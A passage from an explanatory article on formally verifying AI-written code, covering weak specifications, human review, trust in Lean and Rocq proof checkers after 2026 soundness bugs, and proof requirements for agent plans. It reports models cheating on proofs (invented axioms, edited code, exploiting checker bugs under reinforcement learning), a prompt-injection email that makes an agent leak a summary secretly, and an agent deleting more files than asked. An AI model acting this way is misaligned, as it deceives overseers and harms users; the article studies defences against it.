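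Existing tests can also supply a specification. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude turned tests of 123 open-source libraries into statements to prove. These were fuzz tests, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*. Proving one of the statements shows that the code won't crash on any input, under stated conditions.

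The requirement that a library never crash is hard to misunderstand, but a library that did nothing would also satisfy it. AI-written security patches can have a similar problem when they are only required to stop a crash. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University gave coding agents 112 real bugs. With Claude Opus 4.7, a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the tests that the project's maintainers had written for the proper fix. For a bug in PHP, one kind of patch stopped the crash by raising an error whenever the input looked unusual, which broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Nobody had formally verified these patches, but a proof that the program never crashes would not have caught the fault in the PHP patch.

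### Breaking the program on purpose

Another way to test a specification is to make a small change that should break the program, called a mutation, and see whether the program can still pass verification. Suppose the only postcondition of `Max` is that `m` occurs in the array. Changing `>` to `<` in the body makes the method return the smallest element, which also occurs in the array. The broken program passes, so the specification is too weak.

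Neither a pass nor a rejection is conclusive by itself. If the change is from `>` to `>=`, the program passes because it still returns the right answer, so the pass doesn't show that the specification is weak. A rejection can also mislead. Suppose the programmer kept the invariant that no examined element exceeds `m`. Changing `>` to `<` violates that invariant, so Dafny rejects the program even though the weak postcondition would allow its result. The tester has to remove the old invariants or have a model look for new ones before counting this rejection as a success for the specification.

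Mutation also measures only how much a specification rules out. If the specification and the program rest on the same misunderstanding, every mutant may fail, and the specification will look excellent. For example, the specification of the ordinary maximum would score very well even if the user wanted the number farthest from zero.

Checking specifications against real bugs avoids some of these problems, because people already agree that the code was wrong. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* examines several bugs that developers accepted into real projects and later fixed. In these cases, a formal specification could distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code, but the project's test suite could not. So even a specification of uncertain quality may catch bugs that tests miss.

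### Comparing with a reference program or a second specification

For some tasks, a slow, simple program is easier to write than a list of conditions. A reference program for `Max` could sort the array and return the last element. The specification is then that `Max` and the reference program return the same value for every non-empty array.

This works very well when the reference is what people want to preserve. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a system that translated 1,276 statements from Rocq to Lean. "Correct" always meant equivalent to the original, so the company could generate the specifications automatically, without anyone judging each case. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship* repeats the company's estimate that the same work would have taken people about 2.7 person-years.

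But the new program also has to reproduce any bugs in the reference. If several answers would be acceptable, the proof allows only the one the reference gives. *AfterVibe* proposes a related test for plain-English specifications, which counts a specification as correct if a model can use it to regenerate code equivalent to the original. This test has the same weakness, because an accurate description of faulty code passes.

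The more serious difficulty is that new software needs a new reference, and a model that misread the request may write the reference too. *AuXSpec* (2026) shows how this happens. Its problems contain each postcondition in two forms, a logical statement and a program that decides whether an output is acceptable, with a theorem that the two always agree. One researcher compared all 300 test problems with their English descriptions, without help from a model, and found specification errors in 14. In 9 of these, a proof had already established that the two forms agreed, but both expressed the wrong condition, and only the human review found the error.

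Comparing two independently written specifications is a better check. If two writers each misread 10% of requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread only about 1% of requests, and they may misread those differently. A proof that the two specifications are equivalent is therefore good evidence that they match the request, and a failed proof often reveals an ambiguity in the request.

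Different AI models may not be independent enough for a comparison of their answers to reveal an ambiguous request. Councilman and colleagues asked six models for a program to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" when one computer manages another. They meant a copy within the managed computer. Every program the six models wrote instead copied the file from the managing computer to the managed one. Comparing the programs would have made the ambiguous request seem clear.

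*claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) reduces one source of shared error by having one model translate the formal specification back into English without seeing the user's request, so it can't use the request to fill gaps in the specification. Another model checks whether the translation and the request express the same requirement. Amster also assembled 3,234 pairs of English requirements and formal statements, across four formal languages, to measure how well such tools work.

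The judge is still a language model and may overlook a small difference between two fluent English sentences. *AfterVibe* cites Verus-SpecGym, a benchmark for turning English into Verus specifications, in which running the specifications exposed errors that AI judges had missed.

### Asking the user to confirm it

Councilman and colleagues argue that only the user can make the final check, because nobody else knows what the user meant. They designed a system, Astrogator, to make that check possible for people who can't program. It works with Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers. The intended procedure is:

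1. A language model turns the user's request into a formal query, which looks like English but has an exact meaning. One example begins "install zsh; set default shell for user="dev" to zsh".
2. The user reads the query and confirms it.
3. A language model writes an Ansible program.
4. Astrogator works out how the program and the query would each change a computer, and checks that the program does what the query requires.
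5. It lists anything the program adds or assumes, such as a user account that must already exist, and the user decides whether that is acceptable.

The query leaves out details that a user is unlikely to know. For example, a program that installs the Python package numpy on Debian has to use the name `python3-numpy`. The query contains only "numpy", and Astrogator looks up the Debian name in a hand-compiled database.

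The team tested the verifier on 21 common tasks. Six older models each wrote ten programs per task, 1,260 in all, and the team ran them on virtual machines to see which worked.

| | Astrogator accepted | Astrogator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct programs | 277 | 57 |
| 926 incorrect programs | 70 | 856 |

Only 26.5% of all the programs were correct. Among those that Astrogator accepted, the share was 79.8%, but that still left about one in five wrong.

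The mistakes show how a readable specification can mislead. Forty-nine of the 70 wrong programs, all for the file-copying task, copied the file from the wrong computer. Astrogator accepted them because the result would be right if that computer had a file with the same contents. It listed that assumption, but the experiment skipped step 5 and accepted the programs anyway. Seven others did something the user would not have wanted. Some programs, for example, always restarted a computer when asked to restart it if necessary. Most people would read "if a restart is needed, restart" as also meaning "otherwise, don't", but the query didn't include that second condition, and Astrogator allows a program to take extra actions.

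The experiment tested only the verifier. The researchers wrote the queries themselves, and no users tried to confirm them, so the results don't show whether people would notice a wrong query. Councilman and colleagues also doubt that the approach would transfer easily to languages such as C or Python. Ansible programs mostly install software, edit files and manage accounts, and a small vocabulary is enough to describe those jobs.

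### How well do people read specifications?

The case for proof usually depends on the specification being easier to review than the code. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) calls this the premise of formal verification, and questions what a proof is worth if the specification is longer or harder to read than the program. The premise seems to hold for some software, such as Microsoft's ML-KEM code, which is several times as long as the core of its specification. But even a short specification can be hard to read, as with the faulty condition for removing duplicates, which fits on one line.

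According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may get a false sense of security when AI automates the specifications. Klein has relevant experience as first author on the seL4 papers. A team that sees the word "verified" could test less and end up worse off than if it had no proof.

The most detailed experiment on reading specifications gives the warning some support. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge rules for a simulated robot playing capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. Each participant saw 30 cases and had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could follow them.

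On average, the participants got 45% right. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did well on the valid rule sets, but they were wrong more than half the time about those that allowed the robot to lose. This is the worst kind of error for a reviewer, who has to notice what a specification wrongly allows. Participants were also almost as confident when wrong as when right.

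Experience with formal methods helped only modestly. Translating the formulas into indented English made no significant difference. This suggests that friendlier wording may not be enough, but the English versions kept the logical structure of the formulas, and Councilman and colleagues' queries are much simpler.

Most of these participants knew little about formal methods, and predicting a robot's path differs from reading a postcondition. People with training do better, according to the earlier studies that Siu and colleagues review. Students in a specification course correctly interpreted the symbols of the language Z 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time, and incomplete operations 63% of the time. Another group of studies found that people familiar with a related logic often made mistakes when translating English into formulas, but tended to do well when translating formulas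 into English. That suggests reviewing a specification is easier than writing one.

Studies in software engineering offer less direct evidence. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023) found that automotive engineers at Bosch had trouble understanding formal notation, though those with a background in formal methods could find and fix inconsistent specifications when a tool explained a counterexample. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones for clarity and apparent accuracy, but these ratings don't show whether the students would have noticed an error. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned comparison of how well readers understand the same five specifications in two formal languages and in ordinary mathematical notation, but has no results yet.

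None of these studies measured whether people find more mistakes in a specification or in the matching code, so the premise remains largely an assumption. The best evidence for it is the *AuXSpec* review, in which one expert found nine errors that the proofs had missed. This shows that careful reading can catch errors, at least when the problems are short and the reader knows Lean.

Developers of verified systems still depend on people to review the specification. Anthropic's FlashProve, a system for proving which language model produced a reply, comes with Lean proofs about its protocol. Its developers don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) notes that a person has to review the Lean statements by hand, with the help of a visual tool.

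Examples may be easier to judge than formulas. *AfterVibe* describes a proposal by Shuvendu Lahiri to judge a specification by particular inputs and outputs. If `Max` required only that no element exceed `m`, a solver could report that the specification allows 100 for [5, 3, 7], and a user who had never seen Dafny could tell that this was wrong. But the examples have to be well chosen. A user who wanted the number farthest from zero would approve the answer 7 for [5, 3, 7], and would notice the misunderstanding only with an array such as [5, −9, 7].

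## Can the proof checker be trusted with AI-written proofs?

Even with the right specification, people have to trust the program that checks the proof, because they don't read most of the proofs that AI systems write. Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied on Rocq to check the 1.6 million lines of their xv6 proof. The most extreme case so far is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the Lean FRO ran the code through Lean's checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

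### Why a short program can check a very long proof

A formal proof is a list of steps, and each step applies one of a few fixed rules to earlier steps. Suppose the only rule is that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B".

| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Given |
| 2 | If A then B | Given |
| 3 | If B then C | Given |
| 4 | B | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 5 | C | Lines 3 and 4 |

To check line 5, a program looks up lines 3 and 4 and confirms that they have the right form. If line 5 cited lines 2 and 4 instead, the program would reject it. The check doesn't depend on what A, B and C mean or how anyone thought of the proof. The same short program can check a proof with a million lines, but it takes longer.

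*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes two ways to build a proof assistant around a kernel, the part of the program that applies the rules of logic. The first stores every low-level step, so that a sceptic can write a separate checker and run it on the stored proof. The second, which Robin Milner devised in the 1970s to save memory, carries out each step and then discards it. The programming language guarantees that only the kernel's rules can produce a theorem, but there is no stored proof for a separate checker to run on. Lean can export its proofs, so other people can write checkers for them.

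An SMT solver's answer is harder to check. If the solver finds values that satisfy a formula, anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. But a Dafny proof depends on the solver's answer that no such values exist, which can't be checked this way. Some solvers can write out a proof of that answer for another program to check. Without such a proof, the user has to trust the solver's entire search.

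Proof checkers don't always have small kernels. Wiedijk (2014), in *response to Lasse Rempe-Gillen*, calls Coq's kernel "a large piece of code" and points out that several other systems, including the B method used for the Paris Métro, have no small kernel. In *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, the mathematician Floris van Doorn says he believes nobody designed Lean's kernel to be as small as possible.

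Adding features to a kernel can make it less reliable. *Lean4Lean*, a paper about a second checker for Lean, reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of any Lean 3 release. Lean 4's kernel gained features for speed, including built-in arithmetic on large numbers and support for more complicated data types, and these introduced some soundness bugs. There is more reason to trust the logic itself, since earlier work had shown that it is consistent if a slightly extended version of standard set theory is.

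### Four faults and the audits that catch them

A theorem that looks proved may be worthless for several reasons, and no single check finds them all. The examples below use a theorem stating that `Max` returns the largest element.

| Fault | Example | Audit that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proof | The author proves that `m` occurs in the array and leaves the rest as a placeholder | Lean's warnings, or the list of axioms if the gap is in an earlier lemma |
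| Added assumption | The author declares, as an axiom, that the first element is always the largest | The list of axioms |
| Changed statement | The theorem says only that `m` is not negative | Comparison with a statement fixed in advance |
| Soundness bug | The kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1, from which any theorem follows | A different kernel without the same bug |

Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists the audits from least to most strict. The first is to look for the blue double check marks that the editor shows beside a finished theorem. They mean the kernel accepted the proof, but they also appear when the theorem depends on a lemma whose proof is missing.

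Lean can reveal hidden assumptions with a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through lemmas. The list normally contains at most three standard axioms. Lean treats a missing proof as an axiom called `sorryAx`, so placeholders appear in the list along with any assumptions the author invented. The command would have exposed the 11 made-up axioms in CryptoProver's early run if they had been written in Lean. The list also shows when a proof relies on the output of compiled code. Accepting such a proof means trusting the compiler too, and outside checkers cannot repeat that step.

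A Lean file can also contain programs that run while Lean is processing it. Mathematicians use them to add notation and automate proofs. A hostile file could use them to change what the word `theorem` means, or to record a theorem without having the kernel check its proof. A tool called lean4checker catches the simpler tricks by rechecking the stored proofs with the kernel.

For proofs from a source that may be trying to cheat, Lean FRO recommends a stricter tool, comparator:

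1. Someone writes the theorem statement in a trusted file before seeing the proof.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a restricted environment that is meant to stop hostile code from affecting the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it runs that data through the kernel and confirms that the theorem matches the one in the trusted file.

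This procedure still relies on the sandbox, the kernel, comparator itself and the trusted statement. If that statement is too weak, comparator will still accept a proof of it.

### Soundness bugs in Lean and Rocq in 2026

AI systems turned out to be good at finding bugs in kernels. A researcher using Claude found seven in the kernel of Rocq. An older forum thread, *Coq trusted kernel code size*, cites a presentation that estimated that the kernel had 18,000 lines of code and that one critical bug was found in it each year. If all seven bugs are critical, they are about seven years' worth at that rate.

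Lean's developers published four rounds of fixes in under two months. The release notes are Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1*, *Lean 4.32.2*, *Lean 4.33.0* and *Lean 4.34.0* (all 2026).

| Date of release | Soundness bugs fixed | Who found them | Would other checks have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 1 | Patrick Hulin, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, comparator was unaffected |
| 28 July | 1, behind the Collatz "disproof" | Ramana Kumar | Comparator alone would not, but an up-to-date independent checker would |
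| 10 August | 3 more, and 1 possible | Not stated | Only 1 of the 3 affected comparator |
| 14 September | 3, of which 1 was in Lean's runtime | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Varied from bug to bug |

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have failed to settle the conjecture for almost a century.

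On 25 July Kumar published a Lean "proof", produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. It contained no placeholders. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, but the proof was invalid. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier tested lean-zip, reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. De Moura published a postmortem on 1 August, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The first fix came one hour after the report, according to the postmortem, and added a missing kernel check on certain data types. De Moura classed the bug as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic.

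Kumar had co-written Candle, a proof checker that is itself verified. A comment in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that he used the bug to publicise a company built on Candle, and that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see that it was cheating.

An unproved theorem can also look proved when the kernel is not at fault. On 9 September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed a nonsensical proof of that theorem with Lean's check marks beside it. The company came across the fault behind it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, so it was a runtime fault, like the overflow that Gopinathan found in April. Lean's developers fixed it in the September release.

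Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz case, names Isabelle as one of many and says someone might find "a new and monstrous bug" tomorrow.

### When does a second checker help?

By June 2026 Lean had an official kernel in C++ and at least three others, two in Rust and one in Lean, according to slides from the Lean FRO (2026). A cautious user can check a proof with several kernels and trust it only if all of them accept it.

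The probability that two kernels both accept a bad proof is the probability that the official kernel accepts it multiplied by the probability that the second kernel accepts it given that the official one did. If the kernels' faults are unrelated and each accepts one bad proof in a thousand, both would accept one in a million. But if the second kernel's code includes a fault copied from the official one, both will accept any bad proof that exploits it, so running the second kernel adds no protection against that fault.

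This happened with lean4lean, the kernel written in Lean. Its code for handling the data types in the Collatz case was ported from the official code, so it had the same bug. Rocq's separate checker had a related weakness. According to a reply in the forum thread on Coq, Rocq's developers merged the checker with the kernel, so the two share code.

Nanoda performed the check that the official kernel was missing, but its old version had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof used both bugs, so it passed both checkers.

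The multiplication above assumes that bad proofs are not aimed at the checkers' weaknesses. An attacker can succeed if each checker has a bug they can find and a single proof can exploit all of those bugs. Suppose, for illustration, that each kernel has a 20% chance of containing a bug that a capable attacker could find. An attacker who can combine the bugs then has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of fooling two kernels, instead of one in a million. A third independent kernel would lower this to 0.8%, so adding kernels still helps, but far less than it does against accidental errors.

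Old versions are especially risky because bug reports are public. Kumar believed that the timing of the two Collatz bugs was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested another explanation, that models had recently become good enough to find the official kernel's bug. The Lean FRO advises keeping both checkers up to date.

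No single second checker would have been best for all three September bugs. An OpenAI agent produced two different false proofs using one of the bugs, and nanoda caught both. Nanoda accepted a false proof based on another bug, though lean4lean probably would have rejected it. The third bug was in Lean's runtime, which lean4lean relies on, so it didn't affect checkers that run without that runtime, such as nanoda, which is written in Rust.

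New kernels also bring new faults. The Lean FRO runs a public test site where anyone can submit a kernel and see whether it rejects a collection of invalid proofs. The site's results page *Checker "rpylean"* shows a kernel accepting an invalid proof. This does no harm if users require every kernel to accept a proof, but relying on that kernel alone would be dangerous.

### Can someone verify the checker?

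A more ambitious defence is to prove that the kernel accepts only valid proofs. Carneiro (2024) wrote his checker, Lean4Lean, in Lean partly so that he could do this. It runs 20 to 50% slower than the official kernel and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Carneiro has proved parts of the checker correct, but one of the main gaps in the proof is support for complicated data types. The Collatz bug was in that area, so the partial proof gave no protection against it.

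A verified checker has a trusted base like any other verified program. Lean checks the proofs about lean4lean, so a bug in Lean could let an invalid one through. Candle takes the same general approach outside Lean, and its verification is already complete, unlike lean4lean's. But Candle uses a different logic, so it can't read Lean proofs directly.

Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models avoids having to verify the most complicated part of the kernel by translating difficult data types into simpler ones and checking the translation. It caught both of the OpenAI agent's false proofs.

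### Honest mistakes and trained cheating

Judging by the 2026 record, a person or model trying to find a valid proof is very unlikely to make a mistake that the kernel misses. All three September bugs required deliberately constructed input and would not have been triggered by ordinary source code. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code before the kernel sees it, would have rejected the Collatz proof's faulty definition. If a proof does rely on a bug by accident, rerunning the stored proof on the repaired kernel will reveal it.

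Systems trained to get proofs accepted are a different case. Metz describes how companies use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to teach AI systems to write Lean. If the reward depends only on whether the checker accepts the proof, exploiting a bug in the checker gets the same reward as finding a valid proof. The benefit of unlimited guessing described earlier exists only if q, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong proof, is exactly 0. If q is one in ten million, a million wrong attempts during training have about a 10% chance of including at least one that the checker accepts. The reward for that proof then makes the model more likely to do the same thing again.

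Models already cheat in cruder ways, such as adding axioms or changing the code they are supposed to verify. They can also find soundness bugs when asked. It is uncertain whether a model has exploited a kernel bug without being asked. Lean FRO says the September discoveries came from adversarial testing. One contributor to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* wonders whether some of OpenAI's reports came from models that were cheating in training, but he offers no evidence.

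In 2022 Paulson imagined a contractor who delivers a "verified" operating system and hides the gaps in its proof, perhaps by tampering with how formulas appear on the screen. He thought that designing a proof assistant to resist this "smacks of paranoia". Lean FRO's validation guide now includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its definition of malicious proofs. This is a precaution, because users can't rule out cheating by a model.

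Checking everything this strictly is slow, which is a problem for anyone who has to check millions of attempts. Axiom, a company building AI provers, acknowledges in the documentation for its *verify_proof* tool that a creative adversary could fool it. The tool trusts the Lean environment so that it can handle large volumes, and Axiom refers users with untrusted code to slower, isolated checkers. That trade-off is reasonable for screening proofs, but the fast check is a poor choice as the only source of reward for a model in training.

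Max and Thomas, who contributed to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether AI cheating will soon fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it and need at least 48 hours to find that it is flawed. He expects reinforcement learning to produce such a proof because it has so often taught models to cheat.

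Thomas, who writes Lean extensions for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks the community would notice them quickly. An exported proof contains no code that can run, so experts can inspect it safely with as many tools as they like. A trick that fools the kernel also tends to look odd elsewhere. For example, writing the Collatz proof's faulty definition as ordinary source code produces an error at once. He worries most about the size of proofs, because a small trick is much harder to find in a hundred million lines than in a hundred.

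Alpöge's proof is large enough to raise that worry in practice, and the people who checked it took precautions. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of participants built the library separately, obtained the same proof file, and then ran several checkers on the exported file to rule out malicious code in the source. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that experts compared the formal statement with the accepted one and audited the axioms, and that the checker nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations.

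This proof could be wrong only if it exploited a fault in each of those checkers, including the versions repaired after the summer's discoveries. That is possible but unlikely, and the checks showed no sign of it. Most verified software gets much less scrutiny. A team that relies only on blue check marks to accept an agent's proof is protected against the agent's honest mistakes but has very little protection against cheating.

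## Can required proofs constrain the code that AI agents write?

A team can reject code from an AI agent unless it comes with a valid proof that it follows the team's written rules. If the proof checker is sound, any code it accepts follows those rules, even if the agent was careless or hostile. The code may still do harm that the rules don't forbid, so the value of the requirement depends on what the rules cover.

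### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists worked out this arrangement in the 1990s for programs from strangers. It can be useful to let an application run its own code inside an operating system kernel, for example to filter network packets, but bad code there can take over the machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that a kernel accept such code only with a proof that it is safe. The next year Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the general method:

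1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It lists the permitted operations and their preconditions, and states what must hold when the foreign code starts and when it returns.
2. The producer writes the program and proves that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient works out, from the code that arrived, the formula that must be true for this code to be safe, and checks that the proof establishes that formula.
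4. If it does, the recipient can run the program any number of times without further checks.

Because of step 3, nobody has to trust the producer. If someone alters the code in transit, the recipient derives a different formula, and the old proof will usually fail. If the proof still succeeds, the altered code is safe too. Necula considered digital signatures weaker, because they show only who produced the code, and trusted people make mistakes or occasionally turn malicious.

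The recipient still has to trust the checking program and the policy. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* addresses the policy, including how to show that it is consistent and that the host computer meets its obligations under it.

Necula's main example was a hand-optimised assembly program that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy required the program to read only valid memory addresses and return an integer. It didn't require the integer to be the sum, so a program that always returned 0 would have passed.

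The parts correspond closely to a coding agent whose changes need a proof:

| Proof-carrying code | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The team that owns the codebase |
| Safety policy | Specifications that the agent can't edit |
| Producer | The agent |
| Proof | The agent's annotations or proof script |
| Check before running | Check before the change enters the codebase |

Necula's general policy covered every program a stranger might send, while a new feature usually needs its own specification. Unlike the stranger, the agent also works in the same files as the policy, so the team has to check each change against its own copy of the specification, with the same kind of safeguards against cheating that CryptoProver needed.

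### A transfer that creates money

Suppose a bank asks an agent for a method that moves money between accounts, and demands a proof that the total of all balances stays the same. The agent writes this in Dafny:

```
method Transfer(b: array<int>, src: int, dst: int, amount: int)
  requires 0 <= src < b.Length && 0 <= dst < b.Length
  requires 0 <= amount <= b[src]
  modifies b
  ensures Sum(b[..]) == old(Sum(b[..]))
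{
  var x := b[src];
  var y := b[dst];
  b[src] := x - amount;
  b[dst] := y + amount;
}
```

`Sum` is a function, defined elsewhere, that adds up a list of integers. The `modifies` line allows the method to change the array, and `old` refers to the value before the method ran. If the balances are 100 and 50, a transfer of 30 from the first account to the second leaves 70 and 80, which still add up to 150. The method would pass any test of this kind.

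To attempt the proof, write S for the total at the start and a for the amount. Replacing one balance with another changes the total by the difference between them. (Dafny would need a short lemma for this.)

- The first write replaces x with x − a, so the total becomes S − a.
- The second write replaces the current balance of `dst`, which we can call z, with y + a. The total becomes S − a − z + y + a, which is S + y − z.

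The total is therefore right only if z = y, meaning that the balance of `dst` hasn't changed since the code read it. That is true when the accounts are different. But if `src` and `dst` are the same account, the first write has already lowered its balance, so z = y − a and the total is S + a. The proof then fails for every amount except 0. For example, if an account with 100 sends 30 to itself, its balance goes to 70 and then to 130, which raises the bank's total by 30.

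Dafny would reject the method. The agent could repair it by reading the second balance after the first write, with `b[dst] := b[dst] + amount`. If an account then transfers 30 to itself, its balance goes from 100 to 70 and back to 100.

The agent could also make the proof pass by adding a precondition that the accounts differ. Callers would then have to ensure this, and if some of them are unverified, the bank could still create money by accident. Preconditions therefore belong in the policy, and a person should approve any new one.

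The repaired method can't create or destroy money, but the rule doesn't restrict whose money moves. The table shows some possible results when the owner of the first account asks to send 30 to the second. The stricter rule in the last column requires `src` to fall by the amount, `dst` to rise by it, and every other balance to stay the same.

| Final balances | What the code did | Total preserved? | Stricter rule met? |
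|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 80 | The requested transfer | Yes | Yes |
| 100 and 50 | Nothing | Yes | No |
| 0 and 150 | Emptied the first account | Yes | No |
| 130 and 50 | Created 80 minus the 50 already there | No | No |

Even the stricter rule permits theft. If a thief calls the method with someone else's account as `src`, the balances end at 70 and 80, exactly as if the owner had called it, so no rule about balances can distinguish the two cases.

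The bank can add the caller to the specification and require that the caller own the account. But the proof then relies on the code that identifies the caller. If the owner's AI assistant orders the transfer by following instructions in a malicious email, the transfer still meets every condition because the assistant has the owner's rights.

### Which rules can a team write down?

Properties differ greatly in how easily someone can state them. In the table, the easiest come first.

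| Property | What the team has to write | What a proof would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Almost nothing, since one definition covers every program in the language | Any wrong answer |
| Information flow | Which data are secret and where they must not go | Leaks through permitted destinations |
| Access rights | Who may do what to which objects | Harmful acts by people with the right to do them |
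| Equivalence to old code | Which behaviour of the old code counts | The old code's bugs |
| Full function | The right result for every input | Anything the conditions leave out |
| Absence of harm | A definition of harm and a model of the world | Anything the definition or the model gets wrong |

The order is approximate, and equivalence could rank higher or lower. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an AI system that translates C into Rust. Equivalence is easy to define for some small programs without side effects, but it is generally harder because the two programs may have very different structures and the specification may cover only part of what they do. The paper would also require the Rust code to be free of specified kinds of security flaw, which means describing what an attacker can do.

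Harm differs from the other properties because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what that person does next. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the system never give advice it believes to be harmful, but this needs a reliable way to read the system's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A team could substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a system that optimises the substitute may reduce complaints without reducing harm.

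A sensible policy for code would require memory safety everywhere, add rules about secrets and access where they matter, and reserve full specifications for a few critical components. General rules such as memory safety also need the least rewriting when the product changes.

### Checking what an agent is about to do

A proof about `Transfer` covers every future run of that method. Agents also act directly, by sending emails, deleting files or buying things. Erik Meijer, a programming-language designer who has worked at Microsoft and Meta, wants to check these actions in a similar way.

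*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) describes an agent with one tool for fetching email and another for sending it. A user asks the agent to summarize her inbox, but one message contains an instruction to send the summary to an outside address and not mention this. The agent follows the instruction, so the attacker has the summary by the time the user sees it. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works because the model doesn't reliably separate instructions from data.

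Meijer's remedy is to "generate, verify, then execute". The model writes its whole plan as a small program before it reads any email. A checker examines the plan before a separate component runs it. An instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step because the plan is already written.

A bad instruction might still have reached the model earlier, through a tool description or the user's request, and the checker is meant to catch the resulting plan. Its rule here is that nothing from the fetched emails may reach the body of a message to an address outside the company. An analysis tool searches the plan for any path from the emails to such a message and rejects the plan if it finds one. The rule would still let the agent send the user's private mail to all her colleagues.

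Another of Meijer's examples shows how easy it is to get such rules wrong. A user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the agent plans to delete every text file, because that takes only one step. If the postcondition requires only that the two files are gone, the plan passes. Meijer therefore gives the deletion tool a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. It requires the tool to leave alone any file that doesn't match its pattern, and Meijer concludes that the bad plan now fails.

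But the plan still passes, because the tool has deleted only files that match `*.txt`, as its contract requires, and the two named files are gone. The user's task also needs a frame condition requiring every file other than `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` to remain. It took an expert in programming languages to write this example, so ordinary users will need help to write such rules.

Meijer has since presented two simpler kinds of check. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of one of his talks, includes a plan written in Lean. A plan can finish, read a file or delete a file, but the safety rule allows only finishing and reading, so no plan that deletes a file can be proved safe. If a plan reads a file, the proof must hold for anything the file might contain, including hostile text. According to the write-up, this proof doesn't protect confidential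 files. It also wouldn't help if the component that runs the plan secretly deleted files while reading them.

*Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) applies the idea to a car dealer whose chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1. The dealer writes down its lowest price for each model, which defines a set R of permitted sales. The agent's plan defines a set P of sales the agent might make. The plan is safe if every sale in P is also in R, and an SMT solver checks this by searching for a sale that is in P but not in R. If the lowest price is $20,000, the $1 sale is in P but not in R, so the dealer's software rejects the plan.

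Meijer argues that an agent's plan should be rejected unless it is proven to follow the rules, because the agent can quickly write another. That reasoning holds for proofs, but repeated attempts are riskier when the rules have gaps, because an agent that keeps trying until a plan passes may find a harmful one that the rules don't forbid.

A policy engine makes a narrower check, deciding whether to allow each request as it arrives, as Cedar does for people using an application. AWS is among the companies interested in using policy engines for agents, and Byron Cook, founder of its Automated Reasoning Group, discusses the subject in Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails* (2026). An engine that judges requests one at a time could allow an agent to read email and to send email, and so miss the leak that results from doing both.

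A monitor that tracks earlier actions can catch the combination, but only after the agent has read the mail. A check of the plan covers every branch before the agent acts. Meijer recommends using both, because some conditions are hard to determine in advance.

### How much gets through?

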